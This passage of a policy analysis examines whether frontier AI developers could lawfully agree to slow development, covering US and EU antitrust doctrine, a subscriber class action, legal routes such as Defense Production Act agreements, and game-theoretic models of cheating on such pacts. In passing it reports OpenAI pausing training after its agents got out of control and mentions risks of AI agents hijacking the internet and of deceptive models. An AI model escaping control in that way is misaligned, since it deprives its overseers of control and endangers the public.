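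Some agreements are *illegal per se*. Once a plaintiff proves that competitors made one, the court doesn't ask whether it did harm or had a good purpose. Price fixing is the standard example, and the Supreme Court treats bare agreements to cut output the same way. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as an agreement to cut output, because the companies would be limiting the quality of their products and how fast they improve.

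Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*. The Supreme Court described its three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
2. The defendants show that it also helps competition, perhaps by creating a product that none of them could offer alone.
3. The plaintiff shows that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

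Plaintiffs lose most cases under the rule of reason but win most per se cases once they have proved an agreement, so the outcome often depends on which test the court applies.

### Why a good motive is not a defence

The Supreme Court has twice rejected arguments similar to the claim that preventing human extinction justifies restraining trade. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden its members to discuss fees with clients who had not yet chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers competing on price would cut corners and design dangerous buildings and bridges.

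The Court refused to consider whether this was true, holding that the rule of reason does not allow the argument that competition is itself harmful. It added that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people, so an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that considers competition too dangerous has to ask Congress for an exemption.

The second case, *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), arose from a boycott by about 100 lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington. In 1983 they stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did within about two weeks. The Court was willing to assume that the old fees had been too low and that the new ones had improved the defence of poor people, but it still held the boycott illegal per se.

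Both cases were about fees, so a court might distinguish them from an agreement to avoid extinction. The engineers decision also assumed that buyers can weigh safety against price, whereas a customer who switches from Claude to Gemini does not reduce their risk of extinction. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who didn't choose the engineer, and the Court still rejected the engineers' safety argument. A judge might be reluctant to punish companies for preventing a disaster, but executives who could go to prison would be unwise to rely on that.

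Encouragement from officials doesn't make an agreement legal either. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach a consensus within the industry first, but similar encouragement didn't protect the oil companies in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940). They had bought surplus petrol to support its price, and argued that federal officials had known about it. The Court replied that even if officials had "winked at" the scheme, only the procedure Congress had created could make it lawful.

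### Three agreements under the two tests

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could probably pool some of their researchers to find ways of detecting deception in AI models, and share the results, without breaking antitrust law. The companies would still compete on everything else, and the research might improve all their products. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when they published tests of each other's models.

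Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement did not cover exchanges about prices, output or business plans. AI researchers who compared ways of stopping a rogue agent would be close to this precedent, but they would lose much of its protection if they also discussed when each company planned to train its next model.

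A common test standard is riskier. If the three companies agree on one test of hacking ability and publish their scores, customers can compare models more easily, which helps competition. But the risk grows if the companies also agree not to release a model that fails, or persuade cloud providers to turn away developers without a certificate. Companies have used standards to shut out competitors before. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to them, even though many state and local governments adopted the code as law.

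A standard for frontier AI would therefore carry less antitrust risk if independent experts wrote the tests, developers outside the agreement could take them on equal terms, and each developer decided for itself what to do if its model failed. Leaving that decision to each developer would make the standard easier to defend in court, but it would also mean that developers were no longer agreeing to slow down together.

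The third agreement is a joint cap on training, such as a promise among the companies that none will use more than 10^27 operations to train a model before July. A court could well call this illegal per se, since the companies would be agreeing only to hold back their products. The companies would reply that judges reserve the per se rule for agreements they know well, and that no court has judged a cap on AI training.

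Even if the companies won that argument, the cap would probably fail under the rule of reason. A cap that works makes models less capable than they would otherwise be, which counts as harm to customers under the first step. The companies' main reason for the cap, the safety of everyone on Earth, isn't a benefit to competition. They could argue that people will buy more AI if they trust it, but the plaintiff could point to the millions who already pay for it, and to independent testing as a less restrictive way to build trust.

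A short wait might be easier to defend as part of a joint project, because courts sometimes allow a restraint that is reasonably necessary for a legitimate collaboration. If the three companies tested one another's new models for dangerous flaws, and each agreed not to build on its own model during the two weeks of testing, they could defend the wait as part of the testing. The defence would be weaker for a 90-day wait, and it would fail if the companies had added the tests only to disguise an agreement to slow development.

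### The lawsuit over the September exchange

A federal court in northern California may soon have to decide whether the chief executives have already made an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, the class action of 18 September, are four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made the subscriptions less valuable by agreeing to improve the products more slowly.

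According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' posts as the acceptance, and contains no leaked emails, secret witnesses or meeting minutes. The plaintiffs say the companies knew the antitrust risk because Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Altman said two days later that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order to stop the coordination.

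The plaintiffs make the argument that succeeded against the engineers. In a line quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they write that antitrust law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They don't claim that the fear of AI is fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if companies control its safety through private agreements.

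ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object if a single company slows down for safety. They see a joint slowdown as a shortcut that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs also accept that the companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. The plaintiffs would have little basis to object to such requests, because the Supreme Court held in the *Noerr* case of 1961 that competitors may lobby together, even for laws that would hurt their rivals.

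The disputes reported so far have been procedural. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs urged the judge on 27 October not to allow it, according to Koenig (2026). The judge denied the request to separate, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. As of early December, no ruling on whether the companies broke the law had been reported.

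The companies' best defence is probably that they made no agreement. None of the replies to Amodei's essay named a speed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, since competitors often behave alike without one. The subscribers can cite *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) in response. In that case, film distributors received an open proposal for joint action and all acted on it, and the Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had made promises to one another.

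In that case, though, the distributors had changed their terms. There has been no clear sign since September that the AI companies have slowed down together. The subscribers also have to show that they were harmed, perhaps by proving that Claude or Gemini would be better today without the exchange. They may well lose because they can't prove an agreement or an injury. The companies would learn little from that outcome about whether an actual agreement, with a number and a date in it, would be legal.

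### How carmakers delayed cleaner cars

The companies' critics can point to two cases in which governments accused carmakers of acting together to slow a technology. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls, shared their patents, and fitted new devices only on dates they all accepted.

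The smog case also shows how competition can expose a false claim that an industry needs more time. The carmakers had said they couldn't fit exhaust controls in California before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers then found they could have their own ready for the 1966 models. They settled the lawsuit in the autumn of 1969 without admitting guilt, and accepted a court order forbidding them to conspire to delay pollution controls.

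The second case ended in July 2021, when the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Between 2009 and 2014, the three companies held technical meetings about AdBlue, a fluid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. A bigger tank allows a car to use more fluid and clean its exhaust better. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should run between refills, so each knew that the others wouldn't clean exhaust much better than the law required. They had not fixed prices or divided up customers, and this was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel purely for holding back technical development.

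The carmakers delayed a technology that protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying one that might endanger it. But a pacing agreement could also hold back safety work. If three developers agreed to spend exactly 14 days on safety work before building the next model, none would have to fear losing customers to a rival that spent 60. An agreement that sets only a minimum avoids most of this problem because every member remains free to be more careful.

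The Commission also told the three carmakers that it was acceptable to standardise the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid and develop software together. American law would probably make a similar distinction between joint research or testing and a joint cap.

### European law

The European rule comes from Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which explicitly forbids agreements to limit technical development. The same article allows an otherwise unlawful agreement on four conditions:

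- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no restriction that the benefit doesn't require.
- It leaves substantial competition in place.

European law is more open than American law to benefits outside the market. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among the makers of most of Europe's washing machines to stop producing and importing the least energy-efficient ones. Customers lost some cheap models, but the Commission counted the environmental benefit to society as well as the savings on electricity bills. An American court applying the Supreme Court's decision in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States would have had trouble counting the environmental benefit.

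A European court could treat a lower risk of extinction as a benefit, and consumers would share in it. The companies would still have to prove that the benefit was real and that no milder restriction would achieve it, which would be hard because researchers disagree widely about the risk. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue if they are wrong. An American waiver wouldn't protect them, because European law also covers foreign agreements that have substantial effects in Europe.

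### The case for government supervision

A supervised agreement would draw on what the companies know about their models. An official could refuse a bad agreement, inspect the companies' records and withdraw approval if they cheated. Some of the legal routes to such an agreement already exist, so the companies could start without waiting for Congress. Officials would also learn which tests and waiting periods work before a legislature made any of them compulsory.

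Supervision would also test whether companies that say they want to slow down mean it. As long as a joint slowdown may be illegal, a company can say that it wants to slow down but that the legal risk prevents it. If the government offered protection from antitrust liability and the company still refused, it would have to give another reason.

A supervised agreement has two serious weaknesses. Companies that refuse to join can still race ahead, and the agreement depends on officials wanting to supervise it. The supervisor may also apply the wrong test. An antitrust lawyer reviewing a 14-day wait considers whether it harms competition too much, but the people at risk need someone to judge whether 14 days is enough. Unless the supervisor can reject the agreement as too weak, it does not answer the argument that companies may not decide how much danger others should bear.

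### Five legal routes

The available routes differ considerably in how much supervision they provide and how much protection the companies get in return.

| Route | Who approves | Who attends the talks | What becomes public | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Nobody; the companies only notify the government | The companies | The members' names and the project's general aims | Rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages |
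| Business review letter | The Justice Department | The companies | The request, the reply and most supporting documents | A statement that the department does not intend to sue |
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | A sponsoring agency and the Attorney General | An official in the chair, the companies and usually any interested person | The agreement, the official findings, and transcripts without secrets | A defence against criminal and civil antitrust claims |
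| State supervision | A state legislature, then state officials | Whoever state law requires | Whatever state law requires | Immunity from federal antitrust law |
| New statutory exemption | Congress, then any official it names | Whoever Congress requires | Whatever Congress requires | As much as Congress grants |

**Research ventures.** Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, their liability is limited to actual damages instead of triple damages. In a hypothetical case, 50 million subscribers pay $240 a year, and a joint project makes their subscriptions worth 5 percent less for one year, a loss of $600 million. Ordinary antitrust damages would be three times that, or $1.8 billion, but a company that had notified the government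 would be liable for only $600 million.

The act would suit a joint laboratory for safety research but would do little for a pace rule, because its definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research, such as a promise to limit their own training runs. Congress extended some of the act's protection to standards bodies in 2004, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might qualify if its procedures were open and balanced. But that protection covers the standards body, not the companies that take part in it.

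**Business review letters.** A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department before carrying it out and ask whether the department would sue. The department may approve, object or decline to answer. It can act quickly in an emergency. In the spring of 2020, it took about a week to clear five medical supply distributors to work with the government and each other to get masks and gowns to hospitals.

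Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could submit their plan for a 14-day wait to the Justice Department now. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's Antitrust Division, has said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". A favourable letter from the department would greatly reduce the risk of prosecution, but it wouldn't stop the subscribers' lawsuit because it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the courts. The department can also change its position later.

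**Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act.** Section 708 of this 1950 law offers the best protection that exists today. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The president, or an agency head acting for him, finds a possible direct threat to the national defence or to preparations for it.
2. An official convenes the companies and chairs the talks. The government announces the meetings in advance, and they are normally open to the public unless secrets come up.
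3. The sponsoring agency certifies that the agreement is necessary.
4. The Attorney General, after consulting the head of the FTC, finds that no agreement less harmful to competition would do the job.
5. The agreement runs for up to five years, under the eye of both antitrust agencies, and the government can renew it.

Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a company that keeps to an agreement made under that section has a defence if a prosecutor or a customer sues it under antitrust law. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it, but the expiry clause exempts section 708, which stays in force unless Congress repeals it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in August 2020 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies in a pandemic.

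That agreement was meant to get more goods to people who needed them. Nobody has used section 708 to slow an industry, and a court might doubt that Congress intended that use. But the law covers agreements that help provide for the national defence, which it defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. An agreement to wait in order to prevent swarms of AI agents from hijacking the internet could plausibly qualify. The obstacle is political, because somebody in the administration would have to determine that the threat exists, and President Trump calls it a hoax.

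A state can shield companies from federal antitrust law if it replaces competition with its own regulation. The Supreme Court set the test in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). California had let wine producers fix the retail prices of their wine, and it enforced those prices without checking whether they were reasonable. The Court held that a state must clearly express its policy of restricting competition and actively supervise the result. California failed the test because it had expressed its policy but had not supervised the prices.

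Later decisions made the second condition stricter. State officials must actually review the terms, have the power to veto or change them, and not be competitors in the industry. SB 53 doesn't authorise companies to slow down together, so California would need a new statute to protect a joint 14-day wait, and staff able to evaluate it. The public would get more from such demanding supervision than from a letter in which the Justice Department states that it has no objection. But opponents would argue that one state isn't allowed to set the pace of a national industry, and Congress could override the statute.

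Congress could create a new antitrust exemption, as it has done before to let competitors reduce a harm together. In 1990 it gave television companies three years to agree on guidelines against violence in their programmes. The three big networks published joint standards in December 1992, and the exemption ended a year later.

A 2006 pandemic law is a closer model for AI. It let the health secretary chair talks among companies developing vaccines and other countermeasures, and let the Attorney General exempt any resulting agreement from antitrust law. For AI, Congress could have a technical agency chair the talks, limit agreements to minimum waiting periods and safety tests, require the agency to publish the terms, and end the exemption after three years.

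Congress would have to be more careful if it wanted the agreement to bind companies that hadn't joined. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the New Deal's industrial codes, which trade groups drafted and the president approved for whole industries, because Congress had handed over its power to make law with too little guidance. In 1940 the Court upheld a scheme for coal in which industry boards proposed prices and a federal commission made the final decision. An arrangement in which an agency could rewrite the AI companies' proposal, within limits set by Congress, would be more likely to survive a court challenge than one in which the agency simply approved it.

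### The dispute over a waiver

In September, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which officials would not have had to attend. By October, as Koenig reported, AI companies wanted a broad exemption that would cover the slowdown itself.

Few people in Washington welcomed the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". He was giving his personal opinion, but he heads one of the two agencies that enforce antitrust law. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by a few large companies "behind an antitrust waiver". Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing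 that there was "no world" in which he would grant a waiver, according to Huamani.

The suspicion comes from antitrust officials of both parties. Lina Khan, who ran the FTC under President Biden, said there was no AI exemption from existing law. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Antitrust Division at the same time, argued that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't forbid it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request "a ruse". It offers a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership" arrives in Washington, which suggests Hanley and Rao don't see the lack of an exemption as a reason to delay them.

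Practising lawyers mostly prefer guidance to a waiver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of unnamed antitrust experts. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, and the most common view was that existing law is adequate but that business review letters or other guidance would help. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose its own experts, so its report is weak evidence of what the profession as a whole believes.

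The sceptics are right that the talks Amodei originally described don't need a waiver, if those talks stay on safety. Companies already share information about cyber threats under existing law, and OpenAI's policy chief saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. A waiver might reassure lawyers, but a letter from the Justice Department would provide most of the same reassurance with less risk of protecting a cartel.

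But that doesn't mean the companies could legally agree on a cap or a common waiting period. Kanter distinguishes sharing threat information from conduct that looks like a cartel, and a Mondaq article likewise describes a coordinated slowdown as a greater concern. Agency guidance can't remove this legal risk. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts doubted that the agencies may weigh safety against competition at all after the engineers decision. Even if the agencies promised not to enforce the Sherman Act, it would remain law and private plaintiffs could still sue.

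Companies making a real pace agreement need a defence that holds up in court, and section 708 is the only existing federal route that clearly offers one. If the president won't use it, they need an act of Congress. But a Congress willing to let three companies agree on a 90-day wait could instead require the wait, which would also bind companies that refused to join the agreement. An exemption makes most sense as a temporary measure when Congress recognises the danger but can't yet agree on a rule.

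## Whether firms would keep an agreement that no law enforces

Even if the government removed the antitrust risk, each company would still be tempted to break an agreement to slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well. But Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination is hard when both companies want it.

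### When cheating pays

Game theorists study agreements that no law enforces as a *repeated game*, in which the same players make a choice each round and can react to earlier rounds. Suppose two firms decide every quarter whether to keep an agreed pace or race. In this invented example, each firm earns a profit of 3 a quarter if both keep the pace and 1 if both race. If only one races, it earns 5 because it takes customers from the slower firm.

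In any single quarter, racing pays better. But suppose each firm values a profit next quarter at 0.8 of the same profit today, and stops cooperating for good once it discovers that the other has cheated. Keeping the pace forever is then worth

3 + (3 × 0.8) + (3 × 0.8²) + … = 3 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 15.

A firm whose cheating comes to light after one quarter earns 5 once and 1 a quarter from then on, which is worth only 9. If the cheating stays hidden for *k* quarters, the cheater earns 5 in each of them before its profit drops to 1, and the total is

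25 − (20 × 0.8^*k*).

This is at most 15 as long as 0.8^*k* is at least 0.5, so the agreement holds if secrecy lasts three quarters but fails if it lasts four.

| Quarters hidden | 0.8^*k* | Value of cheating | Does the agreement hold? | Fine needed on detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 9.0 | Yes | None |
| 2 | 0.640 | 12.2 | Yes | None |
| 3 | 0.512 | 14.8 | Yes | None |
| 4 | 0.410 | 16.8 | No | 4.4 |
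| 5 | 0.328 | 18.4 | No | 10.5 |
| 6 | 0.262 | 19.8 | No | 18.1 |

A fine can restore the agreement. A firm that cheats undetected for four quarters is 1.8 units better off than an honest firm. It would pay the fine a year after it started cheating, when a unit counts for only 0.41 as much as it did at the start, so the fine has to be about 1.8 ÷ 0.41 = 4.4 units. If a unit is worth $1 billion, that is $4.4 billion. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so a pace law with penalties on that scale would deter almost no firms.

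The firms could promise to pay each other such a fine, but a court might refuse to enforce it if the agreement broke antitrust law. Their threat to race forever after a breach isn't fully believable either. Once both are racing and earning 1 each, both would gain by forgiving the breach and returning to the agreement, where each earns 3. A firm that expects to be forgiven is less deterred from cheating.

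Whether a firm keeps the agreement depends as much on how it values future profits as on how soon cheating would be detected. A firm that values next quarter's profits at 0.9 of this quarter's would keep the agreement even if cheating could stay hidden for up to six quarters, but at 0.7 it would do so only if cheating could stay hidden for no more than one. A company that expects self-improving AI to settle the race within a year has reason to give later profits little weight, so the agreement would be most likely to fail when the danger is closest.

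False alarms also weaken the agreement. If there is a 5 percent chance each quarter that one firm wrongly concludes the other has cheated and ends the agreement, cooperation is worth 13.3 instead of 15 and survives two quarters of secrecy instead of three. Vague terms would make such mistakes common, because two developers could easily disagree in good faith about whether a new model "advances the frontier".

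A company could hide a breach of the agreement for a year, because outsiders rarely see a model that a company uses only for its own research. Google's three break-ins of May 2026 did not become public for four months, even though the victims were other companies.

### More firms, holdouts and lasting leads

The game has only two players, while a real agreement might have five. If each member had a 90 percent chance of keeping its word for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would do so would be 81 percent with two members but only 59 percent with five. A member that suspected cheating would also have more suspects, and if it responded by racing, it would punish the honest members along with the cheater.

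A firm can weaken the agreement by refusing to join it. Suppose a third firm stays out and takes enough customers that the profit each member earns by keeping the pace falls from 3 to 2. With the other numbers unchanged, the agreement holds only if cheating stays secret for no more than one quarter. Meta would be a plausible holdout, since Zuckerberg rejects a common slowdown.

The most serious omission is that a lead may become permanent. In the game, a cheater loses its advantage as soon as the other firm finds out. If its head start lets it keep earning more than 2.5 a quarter, cheating pays even when the rival notices after a single quarter. Recursive self-improvement could make a lead last. A regulator could remove the advantage by forbidding the cheater to use its model until the others had caught up, but rivals have no such power.

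*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which the winner gains a sizeable advantage. In the model, the players race however large the catastrophe they all risk. A company has little reason to hold back for fear of a shared disaster if it expects a rival to cause that disaster anyway.

### When the fear of disaster is enough

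Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful, under certain conditions. They published this second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 12 days after Amodei's September essay. In the model, two firms each choose how fast to improve their AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible.

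Whether the firms slow down depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the growth in profit they would give up. Suppose a firm's own progress at top speed raises its profit by 40 percent a year, its rival's progress at top speed lowers it by 20 percent, and safety research moves at half of top speed. If both firms slow to the speed of safety research, each gives up 10 percentage points of annual growth. A firm that slows down alone gives up 20. Their results for a constant risk are then as follows:

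- **Below 10 percent a year**, the firms can't sustain a lasting slowdown, because either would gain by racing.
- **Between 10 and 20 percent**, both a race and a slowdown are stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.
- **Above 20 percent**, a slowdown is stable and an unconditional race is not.

If the median risk estimate in the AI Impacts survey referred to a single decade, it would be only about 1 percent a year. At that level of risk, firms that cared only about profit would race. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only its own profits in a disaster, and they note that firms would slow down more readily if they also counted the harm to society. A private agreement would therefore depend heavily on executives' consciences, unless the risk were far higher than most researchers believe.

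Secrecy shrinks the middle range because, if nobody can see a model until its developer deploys it, a cheater can build a lead that its rival never closes. With the numbers above and profits discounted at 30 percent a year, their formula puts the limit on secrecy at about six months when the annual risk is 11 percent and about three years when it is 15 percent. Faster safety research also makes cooperation easier, since firms then lose less growth by waiting for it.

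*Racing to Ruin* models a race between two firms in which stopping is permanent and each firm fears that the other may be a fanatic that will never stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster comes. Even firms with some trust would each prefer to stop only after seeing the other stop. Slightly better monitoring can make them more reluctant to stop first, because each loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Monitoring helps both firms stop only if it is fast enough.

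### Racing to the precipice

An older model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), suggests that information itself can be dangerous. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI is more likely to cause a disaster the less safety it kept.

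The danger also depends on how much teams dislike losing, and on how widely their skill varies compared with the speed a team gains by abandoning safety altogether. A team with the maximum dislike of losing considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table uses the paper's formulas for that maximum, with a range of skill twice as large as the gain in speed.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
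|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's skill | 42% | 67% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous in every row. Knowledge does too, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. But more rivals can lower the risk when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. If the range of skill is five times the gain from abandoning safety and teams dislike losing half as much as a disaster, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams cut safety under those conditions, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

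This result is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's, in which openness helps firms cooperate, because the teams in the older model race only once, with no agreement to protect and no chance to respond to a cheat. The effect of openness therefore depends on what a company learns about its rival. It needs to know whether the rival waited as agreed, but news that the rival's next model is nearly finished might start the race the agreement was meant to prevent. An inspector could report breaches to every member and keep the details of each company's progress private.

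### Promises kept, revised and broken

Frontier developers have published no agreement with one another on pace, so the best evidence of whether they would keep one is their record on other promises. A company breaks a promise if it fails to meet the terms still in force, but revises it if it announces new terms first.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends revising early safety commitments. He compares them to the first version of a product, which a company releases, tests and improves. Companies often described the commitments as preliminary, so changing them later need not be a betrayal. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise them and whether they settle the questions left open. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, which has revised its own safety policy several times.

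In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release, protect the models' weights and publish reports on what the models could do. In a 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies, including some that joined later, on their public disclosures. The average score was just over half of the possible points, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 percent. The average for protecting weights was only 17 percent, though this may be unfair to a company that guards its weights well and says little about it.

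At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, made a stronger promise. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below set thresholds. This second commitment limits the pace of development, though each company sets its own thresholds and can raise them.

| Promise | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
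| OpenAI, 2023: a fifth of the computing power it had then secured for research on controlling superintelligence | OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Fortune reported that it never received that share | Broken, if Fortune's sources are right |
| Google, 2023: a public report on each significant new model | The first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared about three weeks after the model's launch in March 2025 | Late, though Google called the launch experimental |
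| Seoul signatories, 2024: a safety framework by February 2025 | METR's 2025 count found 12 companies with published frameworks | Kept by many, broken by the rest |
| xAI, 2025: a final framework within three months of its draft | xAI published it about three months after the deadline | Late |
| Anthropic, 2023: a pause if safeguards fell behind | Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026 | Revised |
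| Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026: employee-like access for evaluators | Evaluators are at work, with less access than that | Partly kept |

Anthropic publicly revised its own policy to drop its pause pledge and gave its reasons. The change is harder to reconcile with its promise in Seoul, because a company that won't stop when its safeguards fall short may develop a model above its own threshold.

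But the dropped pledge is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would keep an agreement with its rivals. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. In the game, that is the position of a firm that keeps to the agreed pace while the other races, and few companies would stay in it for long. An open withdrawal would also have warned the other members of an agreement at once, whereas a firm gains from secret cheating in the game only because the others find out late.

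Companies have also held back when they had something to lose by it. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release in the spring of 2026 because hackers might exploit it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. OpenAI paused training twice after its agents got out of control, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. A theory that treats the companies as pure profit-seekers would have trouble explaining all of these decisions. But each was made by one company alone, most of the pauses were short, and several followed an embarrassing incident, when carrying on would also have hurt the company. None shows that a company would honour a promise for years while a rival was overtaking it.

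### What came out after September

Companies kept launching models after the calls for a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Sol by mid-November, when Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol'a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ* listed it as a competitor to Google's newest model.

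Google was the busiest company. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks: Argon, introduced on 1 October, then Hydrogen, Carbon and Neon, which replaced Argon. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* claims that the model ranks first on an index of coding agents and third on a general index of intelligence, behind larger and slower models. It also describes Neon directing several Hydrogen agents at once on software projects.

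No company broke a promise here, because none had promised to release fewer models. Altman's statement that progress should be slower than it could be is almost impossible to check, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast it could have gone. Some of the new models were cheaper or faster versions of existing ones and may not have advanced the frontier. For example, Free Press Journal reports that Neon was only a small improvement on Carbon by one independent measure.

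In the repeated game, each firm knows what keeping to the agreed pace means and can tell when the other has stopped. But after September, the companies had no number or date that anyone could use to identify a breach.

### Developers in China

Chinese developers would remain outside any purely American arrangement. A private agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't bind DeepSeek, and Congress can't impose a waiting period on a laboratory in Hangzhou. The US government can't control the pace of Chinese companies, but it can influence it by restricting what they buy from the United States or sell there.

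If American developers must stay ahead of China, they can slow down alone only until their lead runs out. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If American developers produced two frontier models a year and lost a full 90 days of progress by waiting after each, they would lose about six months a year. A six-month lead would be gone in one year and a twelve-month lead in two.

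Waiting would probably set American companies back by less than that. They would continue their research during the wait, and Chinese developers learn from American models, so an American slowdown would slow them somewhat too. TheZvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks it is, especially if Chinese companies had to advance the frontier themselves instead of following it.

The United States would also lose less by waiting if its models were secure. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that China's government is already stealing the weights of American models, and says nobody in Congress likes this. If it is, the American lead is smaller than it appears, because China can take the results of racing ahead. A law that made companies protect their weights before training stronger models would slow them down but preserve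 more of their lead.

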